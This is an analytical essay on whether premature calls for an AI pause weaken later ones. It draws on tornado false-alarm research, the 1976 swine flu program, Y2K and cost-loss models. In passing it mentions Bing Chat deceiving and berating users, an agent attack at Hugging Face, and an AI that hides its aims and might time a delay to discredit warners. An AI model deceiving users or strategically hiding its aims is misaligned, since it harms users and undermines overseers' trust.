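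Concern was also high in autumn 2026. In October, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to a comparison of surveys by Our World in Data.

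These polls can't form a single trend because each asked a different question. In October 2025, a commenter on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quoted another poll in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. The match with AP-NORC's figure is a coincidence. The autumn 2026 polls also came during or soon after weeks of headlines about Coxon and the chief executives, which could have temporarily raised the numbers.

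More importantly, the cry-wolf effect is about what people do, not how concerned they feel. A person could be very worried about AI and also think that everyone calling for a pause is a fraud. Such a person would count as concerned in a poll but would not help Amodei.

The main audience for a call to pause AI is the few companies that would have to slow down and the few governments that could make them. Voters matter through the pressure they put on both, so useful measures of their response would be letters to legislators, votes, and willingness to accept higher prices or slower products.

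### Has anyone's response weakened?

Companies' response is hard to study because none paused in 2023, so compliance could not fall after that. Responses have grown since then. Musk, who had dismissed Coxon's warnings as a "psy op", endorsed Amodei's essay days later. Amodei writes that the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and that a White House accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. According to Specht, an index of chipmakers' shares fell more than 5 percent in a single session after the chief executives spoke. Some investors, whether or not they believed in the danger, may have sold because they expected companies to buy fewer chips.

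The earlier letter may still have hurt the credibility of later calls for a pause. Between 2023 and 2026, the evidence of danger grew and the people calling for a pause became more powerful, so the response could be expected to grow even if the letter had done some harm. It might have grown more without the letter.

AI safety was prominent in public debate in 2023, when Britain held a summit on it at Bletchley Park. By January 2026, Amodei was complaining that politicians had turned to AI's opportunities although "real danger" was considerably closer, according to The Irish Times (2026). This shift is one sign that warnings may have lost credibility, but it could be explained equally well by governments wanting economic growth or fearing that they would fall behind a rival.

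Governments that refuse to slow down AI usually cite rivals. The US Treasury said in September, "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Anthropic similarly says that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead. A government or company can believe a warning and still not act on it, like the mobile-home residents in Georgia who had nowhere safe to shelter.

An experiment could separate disbelief from these other causes, at least among the public. No published study seems to have tested repeated AI warnings the way Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested repeated weather warnings. Researchers could give a random half of their participants an accurate account of the 2023 letter and what happened afterwards, show everyone the same new warning, and then offer them the chance to message their representative. The difference in the share of each half who send a message would measure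 how much being reminded of the earlier call weakens the response to the new one.

The experiment would have to be large. If 20 percent of people would normally send the message, and the earlier call reduced that share by 8 percent, as false alarms did in the weather game, it would fall only to 18.4 percent. Researchers would need about 9,500 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

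### Warnings about speed and warnings of harm

The record is clearer for forecasts of how fast AI will improve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

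This supports people who warned that AI was moving faster than society realized. It is also some reason to trust the September callers on timing, though they may be a little early. Amodei's record fits that pattern. In early 2025 he said that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months, and a year later Fortune (2026) judged this largely true at Anthropic. Anthropic's count for May 2026, which leaves out scripts and experiments, put the share at more than 80 percent.

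Todd's results don't show whether fast progress leads to disaster. Someone could predict test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether agents will turn on their users. Amodei's warning depends on a swarm being both capable and badly aligned. The forecasting record is a fair guide to when a capable swarm might arrive, but his evidence for bad alignment is mainly the Hugging Face attack and similar, milder incidents at other companies.

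## What carries over from tornado warnings to AI pause calls

Tornado research gives some reason to expect that a premature call for an AI pause would weaken the next one, but it doesn't show by how much. Some differences between the two kinds of warning make a loss of credibility more likely, and others make it less likely. Two closer precedents are a vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came and the year-2000 computer problem. Both drew ridicule, but specialists seem to have been better prepared afterward.

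People who worry about premature calls rely on an argument by analogy:

1. False alarms reduce people's response to later tornado warnings.
2. Calls to pause AI are warnings of the relevant kind.
3. So premature calls to pause AI reduce the response to later ones.

The first premise is probably true, though the effect is modest. The casualty studies and the telephone interviews support it, but the larger online surveys do not. The second premise is harder to judge. It requires pause calls to resemble tornado warnings only in whatever makes people less likely to respond after false alarms.

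Nobody knows what carries over from tornado warnings to calls for an AI pause, because it is unclear why people shelter less in places with many false alarms. If residents remember false warnings and discount new ones, the same could easily happen with AI. But the reason may instead be that officials in those places are slower to sound the sirens, or that fewer homes have basements, in which case the tornado result has no bearing on AI. Residents barely notice how often local warnings are false, which counts against the first explanation, the one that would carry over most easily.

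### A handful of calls and no final score

An Alabama household may sit through dozens of tornado warnings in a decade. The public heard about four prominent calls to slow or stop AI between March 2023 and September 2026. That is too few to make people weary of warnings the way a siren every other week might.

But each call makes up more of the record. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next warning is true, for someone who knows only how earlier ones turned out:

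(hits + 1) / (warnings + 2)

After 40 tornado warnings, 10 of them correct, a resident would put the chance that the next one is correct at 11/42, or 26.2 percent. One more false alarm would lower it to 25.6 percent. Someone who had never heard a warning about AI would start at one half and drop to one third after a single false alarm.

Real listeners know more than this and learn more slowly. South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Fran in 1996 about as readily as they had for Bertha, which had missed them. The small number of pause calls probably makes a loss of credibility less likely, although one conspicuous failure could do more damage than one false tornado warning.

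People also find out whether a tornado warning was right, usually within the hour. Most calls for an AI pause have no end date, so there is no set time when everyone learns that the caller was wrong. This should slow any loss of trust, but it also gives callers little chance to regain trust by being right, as forecasters are with about one in four tornado warnings.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is more pessimistic. It claims that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. If so, every year without a disaster would count against the people warning of extinction, and if they were right, nobody would be left to give them credit. A smaller disaster might not help them either. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies could argue that they needed to build better AI faster to defend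 against the next one.

The lack of an answer therefore makes erosion less likely over a year or two and more likely over a decade or two.

### Callers with something to sell

The National Weather Service issues official tornado warnings and earns nothing from them, whereas anyone can call for an AI pause, and some of the people calling for one run AI companies. In September 2026, Axios noted that AI labs had spent years warning of extraordinary danger while their business grew enormously.

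Having many callers for an AI pause could limit how much any one of them damages the credibility of the others. Amodei, for example, distanced himself from the 2023 letter. But listeners don't always distinguish between the callers. The Internet Governance Project treated Anthropic's June 2026 proposal as a revival of the 2023 one.

AI companies' commercial motive matters more. A Swiss study, *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, explains that researchers distinguish trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives. For most people, a false tornado warning raises doubts only about competence, but a false alarm from an AI company also raises doubts about motives, which a better forecasting record would do little to resolve.

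Something like this happened in France in 2009, when the government ran a large vaccination campaign against a new strain of swine flu. Critics attacked its cost, its alarmist tone and the conflicts of interest of some ministry advisers, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*. Only 8 percent of the population took the vaccine. Suspicion of motives can't fully explain the low uptake, because people also worried about the vaccine's safety, and family doctors resented a plan that sent patients to vaccination centers instead of to them. Still, this difference makes pause calls more likely than tornado warnings to lose credibility.

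### Stopping alone and stopping together

A family can shelter from a tornado whatever the neighbors do, but AI companies and governments worry that if they stop alone, a rival will take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Both sides would rather stop together than race, but each would rather race than be the only one to stop. Suppose that a state values stopping together at 4, racing while its rival stops at 3, racing against its rival at 2, and stopping alone at 0. If q is the probability that the rival stops, then stopping is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Stopping is the better choice only when

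q > 2/3

In this example, an earlier false alarm that lowered q from 0.5 to 0.4 would change nothing, because the state was going to race anyway, but one that lowered q from 0.7 to 0.6 would turn a joint pause into a race. Tornado sheltering has no such threshold, so when people trust warnings slightly less, slightly fewer families take shelter.

For now, companies and governments seem far from the point where a warning would make them pause, so lost credibility probably does little harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about actual accidents. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a limited disaster makes the players think the danger is greater but hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first, and under some conditions it speeds them up. A disaster slows them only if it is bad enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for harm,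 that change what they stand to gain.

How close the rivals can get to the threshold depends on whether they can check on each other. *The Manhattan Trap* is fairly optimistic, because satellites could see the huge data centers a superintelligence project would need, and because even imperfect checks would be enough if both sides prefer to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is less optimistic, because AI research needs relatively few chips compared with a large training project, and chips and data centers are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, financial records and interviews with researchers. If checking improves, q rises toward the threshold, and any credibility that earlier callers have lost starts to matter.

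### A small audience and a large bill

Tornado warnings go out to everyone under the storm, while a pause needs the agreement of a few dozen executives and officials, who can ask for the evidence and question the people who produced it. They can tell a reasonable warning that didn't come true from a careless one more easily than a household can, so a false alarm should reduce their trust less.

But people in small groups watch one another, and may not report a danger if the others seem unconcerned. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported it 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, discusses the experiment in an essay on whether AI will ever have a "fire alarm", an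 event after which nobody feels foolish for being afraid.

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work this way, since people often ignore them. She expects concern to grow as evidence accumulates and "brave people" speak up early despite the embarrassment. If she is right, an early call can make the next one easier to heed, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared in September 2026, which at least fits her account.

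Responding to a pause call also takes much longer. A tornado warning usually takes up less than an hour of a family's time, while the laboratory pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have lasted at least six months. People who give up that much for a false alarm have more reason to be angry than people who lose half an hour. So far no company has paused, so there is no pause to resent. The size of the request therefore makes a call less likely to erode credibility if everyone ignores it, and more likely to do so if companies obey it.

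### Why the tornado coefficients don't transfer

The best tornado estimate, Sutter and Simmons's coefficient for deaths, is unsuitable even as a rough guess for AI. It comes from comparing states and years whose false-alarm ratios differed over many warnings, so it doesn't measure how one more false alarm would change the response to the next call for a pause.

Turning the first into the second requires a record to add the false alarm to, and the answer depends almost entirely on which record one chooses:

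| Record before the new false alarm | Change in the ratio | Implied change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 30 false alarms in 40 warnings | 0.750 to 0.756 | +0.5% |
| 1 warning, which was a hit | 0 to 0.5 | +48% |
| 3 warnings, all false alarms | 1 to 1 | None |

The top row resembles a year of tornado warnings in one state. The other two are closer to AI, where people disagree about which row describes the past. Sutter and Simmons's data also don't support such large jumps, because the ratio typically varied by far less. The coefficient may partly measure lasting differences between states, so even the 0.5 percent may not be the effect of an alarm.

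The telephone interviews have the same limitation, because they also compare counties with different false-alarm ratios. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' weather game is closer to what is needed, because it assigned false alarms at random. But its players bet a few hundred points on imaginary seasons and had no rivals, and the forecaster was not selling them anything.

### Two laboratories with private evidence

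*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from features of AI development that the tornado analogy leaves out. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past, so it resists change even when conditions change. The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they keep the level of risk at which they would act too high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Tornado forecasters seem to have raised their threshold to avoid false alarms, but a laboratory in the trap would hold back however good its record was.

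The other result is that a laboratory that discloses only the evidence that makes a danger look severe can destroy its rival's trust in anything it shares. Suppose a harmless system produces an alarming result in 5 percent of tests. If a laboratory runs a single test and gets an alarming result, its rival should worry. But a laboratory that runs 20 tests on a harmless system will get at least one alarming result 64 percent of the time. A rival that doesn't know how many tests there were can learn very little from seeing one alarming result.

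Companies can also disclose too little. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant was sometimes deceptive and aggressive toward users, and Microsoft never published a report on the incidents, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Rivals and regulators who know that companies leave things out have reason to discount what they do disclose.

Neither result in the model depends on a false alarm. A laboratory whose warnings had all come true could still lose its rival's trust because of how it chose its evidence. The second premise of the analogy is therefore weakest for warnings between companies. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, which suggests that a worried laboratory should share tests that competitors can run on their own systems. The paper also proposes a way to score early warnings.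 It is based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that hides its aims from developers.

The model is not based on data, and real races have more than two competitors. Evidence of how experts and officials behave after an alarm they obeyed has to come from outside AI.

### The vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memo that the government could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed and announced the program himself.

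Vaccinations began in October and reached 45.65 million people (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013, *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*). The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Then doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The extra risk was about one case per 100,000 people. Officials stopped the program on December 16.

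The 1976 swine flu warning was heeded, but by the strict definition it was a false alarm. The vaccination program had a budget of $137 million, but many people believed it had cost $1.9 billion because newspapers had reported the size of the whole spending bill that contained it, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006).

What happened next is the useful part. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) follows federal flu policy for about a year after the program ended:

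- In late January 1977 an ordinary flu strain broke out in a Miami nursing home. Within ten days Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, released the suspended vaccine that covered it to people at high risk. He made the decision after a meeting open to the press and public, and the Washington Post praised the openness.
- In March he approved plans for the next winter with no federal flu program at all, as in 1975.
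- In early 1978, with a strain called Russian flu arriving, he asked Congress for $15 million and a permanent program for people at high risk. Some members of Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

So the false alarm did later hurt the people who had raised it when they dealt with the legislators who controlled the money. The response continued, but on a smaller scale than planned. The government bought 3.4 million doses for the 1978–79 season and 2.4 million for the next one, where the original plan had been 8 to 9 million. Doctors and clinics gave about 1 million of the first purchase and more than 1.4 million of the second. Iskander and colleagues blame budget limits for the shortfall and for the end of the program after 1980. Distrust may explain some of those limits, but the federal effort was still larger than it had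 been before the false alarm. The first US pandemic plan also dates from 1978.

The public's later response is harder to interpret. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, states that public health credibility suffered. According to *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, when another swine flu arrived in 2009, officials felt the need to explain the 1976 cases on a government website. Yet a survey of 2,067 adults that spring implied that 49.6 percent would take the new vaccine (Maurer, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Does Receipt of Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Predict Intention to Receive Novel H1N1*). Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the events of 1976. Nor can anyone separate the effect of the pandemic that never came from the effect of the nerve disorder. A vaccine that harms people is a good reason to hesitate over the next one, even if the original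 warning was sound.

Neustadt and Fineberg trace part of the trouble to how officials presented the risk. Officials called a pandemic a strong possibility but refused to give a probability. By July there were no new cases, but a pandemic was still possible, so Ford had no grounds for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that advisers should have said at the start what evidence would make them change the plan, and what they would change it to.

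They would also have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to everyone. Only manufacturing was urgent, because vaccine makers grow the virus in fertilized eggs and the roosters needed to fertilize them were about to be slaughtered. One member of the advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. Had officials done so, the same false alarm would have cost money, but the vaccine would not have paralyzed anyone. The AI equivalent would be to build the means of verifying a pause before asking anyone to start one.

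Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Thirty years later, he and Millar, another self-described insider, still argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than underreact.

### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would fail or produce nonsense on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent more than $100 billion on repairs in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide, according to Scientific American, and very little went wrong.

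Unlike most warnings about AI, the Y2K warning had an exact date, but people still disagreed afterward about how serious the threat had been. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations, testified that everyone he knew who had worked on the problem believed they had avoided a major failure. David Quinn, who ran a software group at British Telecom, told InfoWorld, in an article that CIO carried, that he had written some of the billing systems himself and knew the dates were wrong. But an engineer who had led the US Air Force's program pointed out in CIO Australia's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* that many chips were never at risk, because their clocks don't follow the calendar.

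The economist John Quiggin complains in *Y2K* that researchers published almost no serious evaluation of how bad the Y2K problem was or whether the spending on it was worthwhile. Many small businesses and schools did little to prepare and fixed things as they broke, so researchers could have compared their failures with those of large organizations that had prepared. If some AI companies slow down and others don't, researchers will have a similar opportunity, which would be worth taking.

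The later response to Y2K looks much like the one after swine flu. Quiggin thinks most people saw "another panic and false alarm", and Newsday reported two decades later that people mostly remember the episode as a joke. In 2005 eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* advised readers to be "especially skeptical of worst-case predictions for technology", the same lesson that critics of AI warnings draw now. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, blamed the experts' vantage point, since clients call in consultants only when a project is in trouble and consultants come to think that every project is. Someone could make the same argument about people whose job is to provoke AI systems into misbehaving.

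According to CIO Australia, the lasting effect of the Y2K bug inside the industry seems to have been better disaster planning and better records of how systems work. But Thomas (2017), in a lecture on the bug, thinks the risk of a catastrophic computer failure is much higher now than in 1999 and that people in charge of computer systems have yet to learn some of the lessons. None of these accounts measures whether companies took the next warning about computers less seriously, so the only evidence on a cry-wolf effect among engineers is a few columns that support it and a few interviews that don't.

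The year-2000 problem is also an easier case than AI in one respect, because each bank could repair its own software, and benefit from doing so, without waiting for its competitors. It shows that expert audiences who benefit from acting alone will spend a great deal in response to a warning that outsiders find laughable.

### Measuring the effect for AI

Research on AI warnings needs designs like those of flu studies. *Trends in influenza vaccination coverage in Portugal from 1998 to 2010* (Pinto, Nunes and colleagues, 2013) used 12 surveys of Portuguese families to test whether three pandemic scares had changed how many people got the ordinary flu vaccine. The design's strength is that it tracks something people do every year, so vaccination can be compared before and after each scare.

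For AI, the closest equivalent to annual flu shots as a measure of whether warnings are still heeded might be how long a company delays a release after a worrying test result, or how much access it gives outside evaluators. Researchers could record these monthly and look for changes after each prominent pause call that seemed to fail. With only a few companies, though, they would need many years of data or a very large effect to detect a change.

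Amodei's essay offers a better opportunity because the dates of its prediction are known in advance. Researchers could interview legislators' staff, regulators and laboratory employees before March 2027, when the window he gave for a takeover of the internet opens, and again after it closes in September. They should ask how likely each person would be to support a pause after a specified new warning, with separate questions about the competence and the motives of the people calling for one. Including a warning about something else, such as a pandemic, would show whether any drop was specific to AI or applied to experts in general.

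If a fifth of respondents change their answer, a panel of 400 people would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a net fall of six percentage points in support. Getting 400 such people to answer twice would be harder. Events between the interviews, such as another attack by AI agents, could also shift everyone's answers at once, so a random half should read a reminder of Amodei's forecast before the second interview.

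A laboratory game could test the ICML model. Pairs of participants would play rival companies, each with private evidence about a shared danger. Researchers would randomly vary how many of a partner's earlier warnings had been false and whether participants could check the evidence behind the partner's new warning. If false alarms reduced trust only among participants who could not check, a company worried about its credibility would gain more from letting rivals check its evidence than from waiting until it was more certain.

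## Counting lost credibility in the decision to call for a pause

If a false alarm would reduce credibility, a pause call is worth making only at a higher probability of danger, often several times the cost–loss ratio. Suppose a catastrophe would do a hundred times as much harm as a pause. Under the plain cost–loss rule, a call is worth making whenever the danger is more than 1 percent likely. But if a false alarm would make developers ten percentage points less likely to heed a later call, that threshold rises to about 6 percent, or to about 20 percent if developers will probably ignore today's call anyway. Nobody has measured how much a false alarm would reduce developers' willingness to heed later calls, and much of the disagreement about calling early comes from different guesses about this.

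### Warning people who tire of false alarms

Roulston and Smith put the cry-wolf effect into the shepherd boy's arithmetic by adding compliance, q, the probability that people act when he warns them. If the chance of a wolf is p, a warning has an expected cost of

qC + (1 − q)pL

because the villagers either pay C to run up the hill or stay at home and risk the loss L. Compliance in turn depends on how readily the boy warns:

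q = t^λ

Here t is his warning threshold, and λ (lambda) measures how much false alarms discourage the villagers from coming. If λ is 0, they always come. If λ is 1 and his threshold is 30 percent, they come 30 percent of the time.

Suppose the boy's probabilities are accurate and evenly spread between zero and one. With c standing for C/L, the village's average cost, as a share of L, is

1/2 − q × [(1 − t²)/2 − c(1 − t)]

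The half is what the village loses if nobody ever responds. The term in square brackets is what it would save if everyone responded to every warning, minus the loss from making the trips. Raising the threshold shrinks this term, because the boy keeps quiet about more wolves, but it also raises q.

When λ is 1 and c is close to zero, the saving is t(1 − t²)/2. This is largest when 3t² = 1, or t is about 0.58. The boy should therefore wait until he is 58 percent sure, even though running up the hill is a tiny burden compared with losing the sheep. With c at 0.01, warning at that threshold instead of at 1 percent cuts the village's expected loss by about 37 percent.

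Raising the threshold for a warning helps more when the villagers are more patient. With the same cost–loss ratio and λ near 0.2, Roulston and Smith put the best threshold at about 0.30, which cuts the expected cost by over half. If the boy warns whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 1 percent, the villagers respond 40 percent of the time. If he waits until the chance is at least 30 percent, they respond 79 percent of the time. He then misses some wolves, but the villagers come for most of the others.

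The gain from choosing the right threshold mostly disappears where confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because people then hardly ever believe the warnings. Roulston and Smith put it at under 5 percent in such cases. For example, if forecasts average 10 percent and λ is 3, the best threshold is about 0.38. The boy then warns on only 2 percent of occasions, the villagers respond to about one warning in 18, and the village reduces its losses by less than 1 percent.

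The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the plain cost–loss rule. Roulston and Smith note that a cry-wolf effect could justify it, but probably only if λ were above 3. They concede that nobody understands well how compliance depends on the threshold. People copy their neighbors and may judge a forecaster mainly on recent warnings, so the best threshold could change from year to year.

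Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods using a model in which trust changes over time. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. How well people prepare depends equally on their trust and on the community's memory of past floods. All else equal, one false alarm in this model adds about 8 percent to the damage from the next correctly predicted flood.

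Even when protective action cost nothing, forecasters in the simulation did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, because false alarms carried an "implicit cost", as Sawada and colleagues call it, by reducing trust. Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare, since people there had few memories of flooding to rely on. Warnings about AI resemble that case more than they resemble flood warnings in a town that floods every few years. But the model's trust figures are assumptions, so it shows how false alarms could do harm by reducing trust, but doesn't measure how large that harm is.

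### A rule for a single call

Both models describe forecasters who warn again and again and can settle on a policy. Someone deciding whether to call for an AI pause has one decision to make now and perhaps another chance later. Besides p, C and L, the decision depends on three quantities:

- q, the chance that developers pause if somebody calls for it now
- d, the fall in compliance with a later call if this one proves to be a false alarm (0.1 means ten percentage points)
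- w, the chance that, after a false alarm, a real danger comes later and somebody warns of it in time

When the later danger comes, every point of lost compliance makes it one point likelier that the world suffers L instead of paying C. The credibility cost of a false alarm is therefore

K = w × d × (L − C)

The caller faces these expected costs:

| | The danger is real now (probability p) | It isn't (probability 1 − p) |
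|---|---|---|
| **Keep quiet** | L | 0 |
| **Call for a pause** | qC + (1 − q)L | qC + K |

Keeping quiet costs pL on average, and calling costs qC + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)K. Calling is cheaper when

p > (qC + K) / (qL + K)

If d or w is zero, K vanishes, q cancels and the threshold is C/L again.

The rule is simplified. It assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss, that C and L stay the same over time, and that a false alarm reduces the caller's credibility by d whether or not anybody paused. It also assumes that the caller never loses credibility by keeping quiet, and that the matter ends if the first danger is real, because either the pause works and settles the question or the catastrophe leaves nobody to hear a second call.

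If C = 1, L = 100, w = 0.5 and d = 0.1, then K is 0.5 × 0.1 × 99, or 4.95, so the loss of credibility from a false alarm is about five times the cost of the pause. Only the ratio of L to C matters, not the units. If developers are sure to heed the call, the threshold is 5.95 / 104.95, or 5.7 percent. If the chance that they will is one in five, the threshold is 5.15 / 24.95, or 20.6 percent. It is higher because the caller still risks the same loss of credibility but is only a fifth as likely to prevent the catastrophe.

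K is slightly too large because it leaves out the time developers save on later false alarms once they have stopped listening. But with these numbers, it would take about 50 later false alarms for that saving to cancel K, and the public has heard only a handful of prominent pause calls so far.

The 20.6 percent figure is more doubtful. If developers would also heed a later call only one time in five, a ten-point fall means that a single false alarm halves the caller's influence. If a false AI alarm instead cut compliance by 8 percent of its former level, as repeated false alarms did in the online weather game, and developers were otherwise as likely to heed a later call as today's, the threshold would be 4.8 percent for any value of q.

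A ten-point fall is easier to believe if developers would be much more willing to heed a later call, say because the evidence will be stronger by then. But strong evidence should also make them care less about who was wrong before. Anyone defending the high threshold has to explain why an old mistake would still put off developers who have good evidence.

### Why huge stakes don't settle it

The credibility cost K still matters even if AI could kill everyone, because K grows along with the loss L. If L rises from 100 to 10,000 and the other assumptions stay the same, the cost–loss ratio falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. But the threshold falls only from 5.7 to 4.8 percent if developers are sure to pause, and from 20.6 to 20.0 percent if there is a one-in-five chance that they will.

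When C is negligible, the rule reduces to

p × q > (1 − p) × w × d

Deciding whether to call for a pause means comparing the chance that the call prevents a catastrophe now with the chance that it is a false alarm that later prevents a pause the world needs. The size of the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Someone who argues that extinction is so bad that any chance of it justifies a call is right that the harm from pausing is small by comparison, but a weaker response to the next call also risks extinction.

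As a rough test, the same inequality implies that holding back makes sense only if a later danger that somebody warns of in time is more than q/d times as likely as the present one. If d is 0.1, the later danger must be more than ten times as likely when developers are certain to pause now, and more than twice as likely when there is a one-in-five chance that they will.

Evan Hubinger estimates a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1 percent for the coming year and 9 percent for the years after, so the later danger is about nine times as likely as this year's. If someone would warn in time of any later danger, a call for a one-year pause is barely worth making when developers are sure to obey, and clearly not worth making when they probably won't. A call for a lasting slowdown that covered the whole decade would be different, because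 nearly all the danger would be on the left side of the inequality.

This also means that nobody can choose p and w separately. Someone who thinks AI will probably never be catastrophic can't also set w at 0.5, so they have less reason to save credibility as well as less reason to call for a pause.

### Calls that work, and silence that backfires

A pause that prevents a catastrophe may look like a false alarm. Bakshi and Pinker (2018), in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations*, modeled this problem for terrorism. A public warning may lead terrorists to postpone an attack. When none comes, the public thinks the warning was a false alarm and responds less to the next one.

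In the rule, this means that the caller also pays K when the danger is real and developers heed the call. The threshold becomes

(qC + K) / (qL + (1 − q)K)

With the same numbers, the threshold rises only from 5.7 to 6.0 percent if developers are sure to pause. The change is small because a call made near the threshold is usually a false alarm anyway, so the rare successful call that looks like a false alarm adds little to the expected loss of credibility.

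An adversary can do more damage by planning for the warning. In *Crying about a strategic wolf*, Kolb and Conitzer (2020) analyze an attacker who deliberately delays to make the expert who warned of the attack look wrong. The resulting "warning fatigue" can also help the defenders, because an expert who fears it is less tempted to exaggerate, and sometimes both the expert and the people taking the advice end up better off. Unlike a tornado, an AI system that was hiding its aims might plan this kind of delay. Even then, the delay would serve the purpose of a pause by giving people time to work on the problem.

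Keeping quiet can cost credibility too, just as missed tornadoes cost forecasters trust. Suppose that a disaster comes, that people survive it, and that those who had said nothing find that compliance with their next warning is lower by s. Their silence then has a credibility cost of its own, M = w × s × (L − C), and the threshold for calling falls to

(qC + K) / (qL + K + M)

If staying silent before a disaster lowers the caller's credibility by ten points, as a false alarm does, the threshold falls from 5.7 to 5.4 percent when developers are sure to pause, and from 20.6 to 17.2 percent when there is a one-in-five chance that they will. A disaster that followed an ignored warning would probably also raise the caller's credibility, which would lower the threshold further. Neither effect applies if the disaster kills everyone.

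Finally, d could be zero, or negative if people respond better after a false alarm. The table shows all the cases, with C = 1, L = 100 and w = 0.5.

| Effect on credibility | Threshold if developers are sure to pause | Threshold if there is one chance in five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A false alarm costs ten points | 5.7% | 20.6% |
| A false alarm costs ten points, and so does a pause that works | 6.0% | 21.5% |
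| A false alarm costs ten points, and so does silence before a survivable disaster | 5.4% | 17.2% |
| A false alarm adds one point | 0.5% | Any probability |

The bottom right entry is absurd if taken literally, since it would justify calling for a pause over a danger the caller knew to be imaginary. Listeners who noticed callers doing that would stop responding, and d would not stay negative for long.

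### How much lost credibility is too much

Solving the rule for d gives the largest fall in later compliance at which a call still pays:

d < q(pL − C) / [(1 − p) × w × (L − C)]

With L still a hundred times C, the limits in percentage points are:

| Chance that the danger is real now | w = 0.5, sure to pause | w = 0.5, one chance in five | w = 0.1, sure to pause | w = 0.1, one chance in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
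| 2% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 1.7 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 20.2 | 4.0 | No limit | 20.2 |

Someone who thinks the danger is 10 percent likely now can call for a pause without worrying much about credibility, unless developers are likely to ignore the call and a second chance to make it is likely to come. If they think the danger is only 2 percent likely, even a small loss of credibility can be a good reason to wait. We can't estimate from tornado data how much credibility a false alarm about AI would lose.

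### The case for holding back

In 2023 a writer on a forum for people who work on AI risk worried that the campaign to draw attention to the risk had been "too successful too soon". The writer thought AI able to threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought useful products and some everyday harm, but nothing like extinction. Leaders who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly just as the danger was becoming acute, and would be harder to convince a second time.

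In the rule's terms, this writer thinks p is low and w is high. With p at 2 percent and w at 0.5, the case for holding back works if a false alarm lowers later compliance by more than about two percentage points. If developers will probably ignore the call, that threshold falls below half a point. Either is a modest assumption. The argument depends much more on when dangerous AI arrives than on the strength of the cry-wolf effect. If it arrives sooner than the writer expected, p rises, and the tolerable loss of credibility rises quickly with it.

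One reader replied that AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if the real danger were decades off, so few people would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another reader worried that impressive products that seem harmless could make people doubt the danger more.

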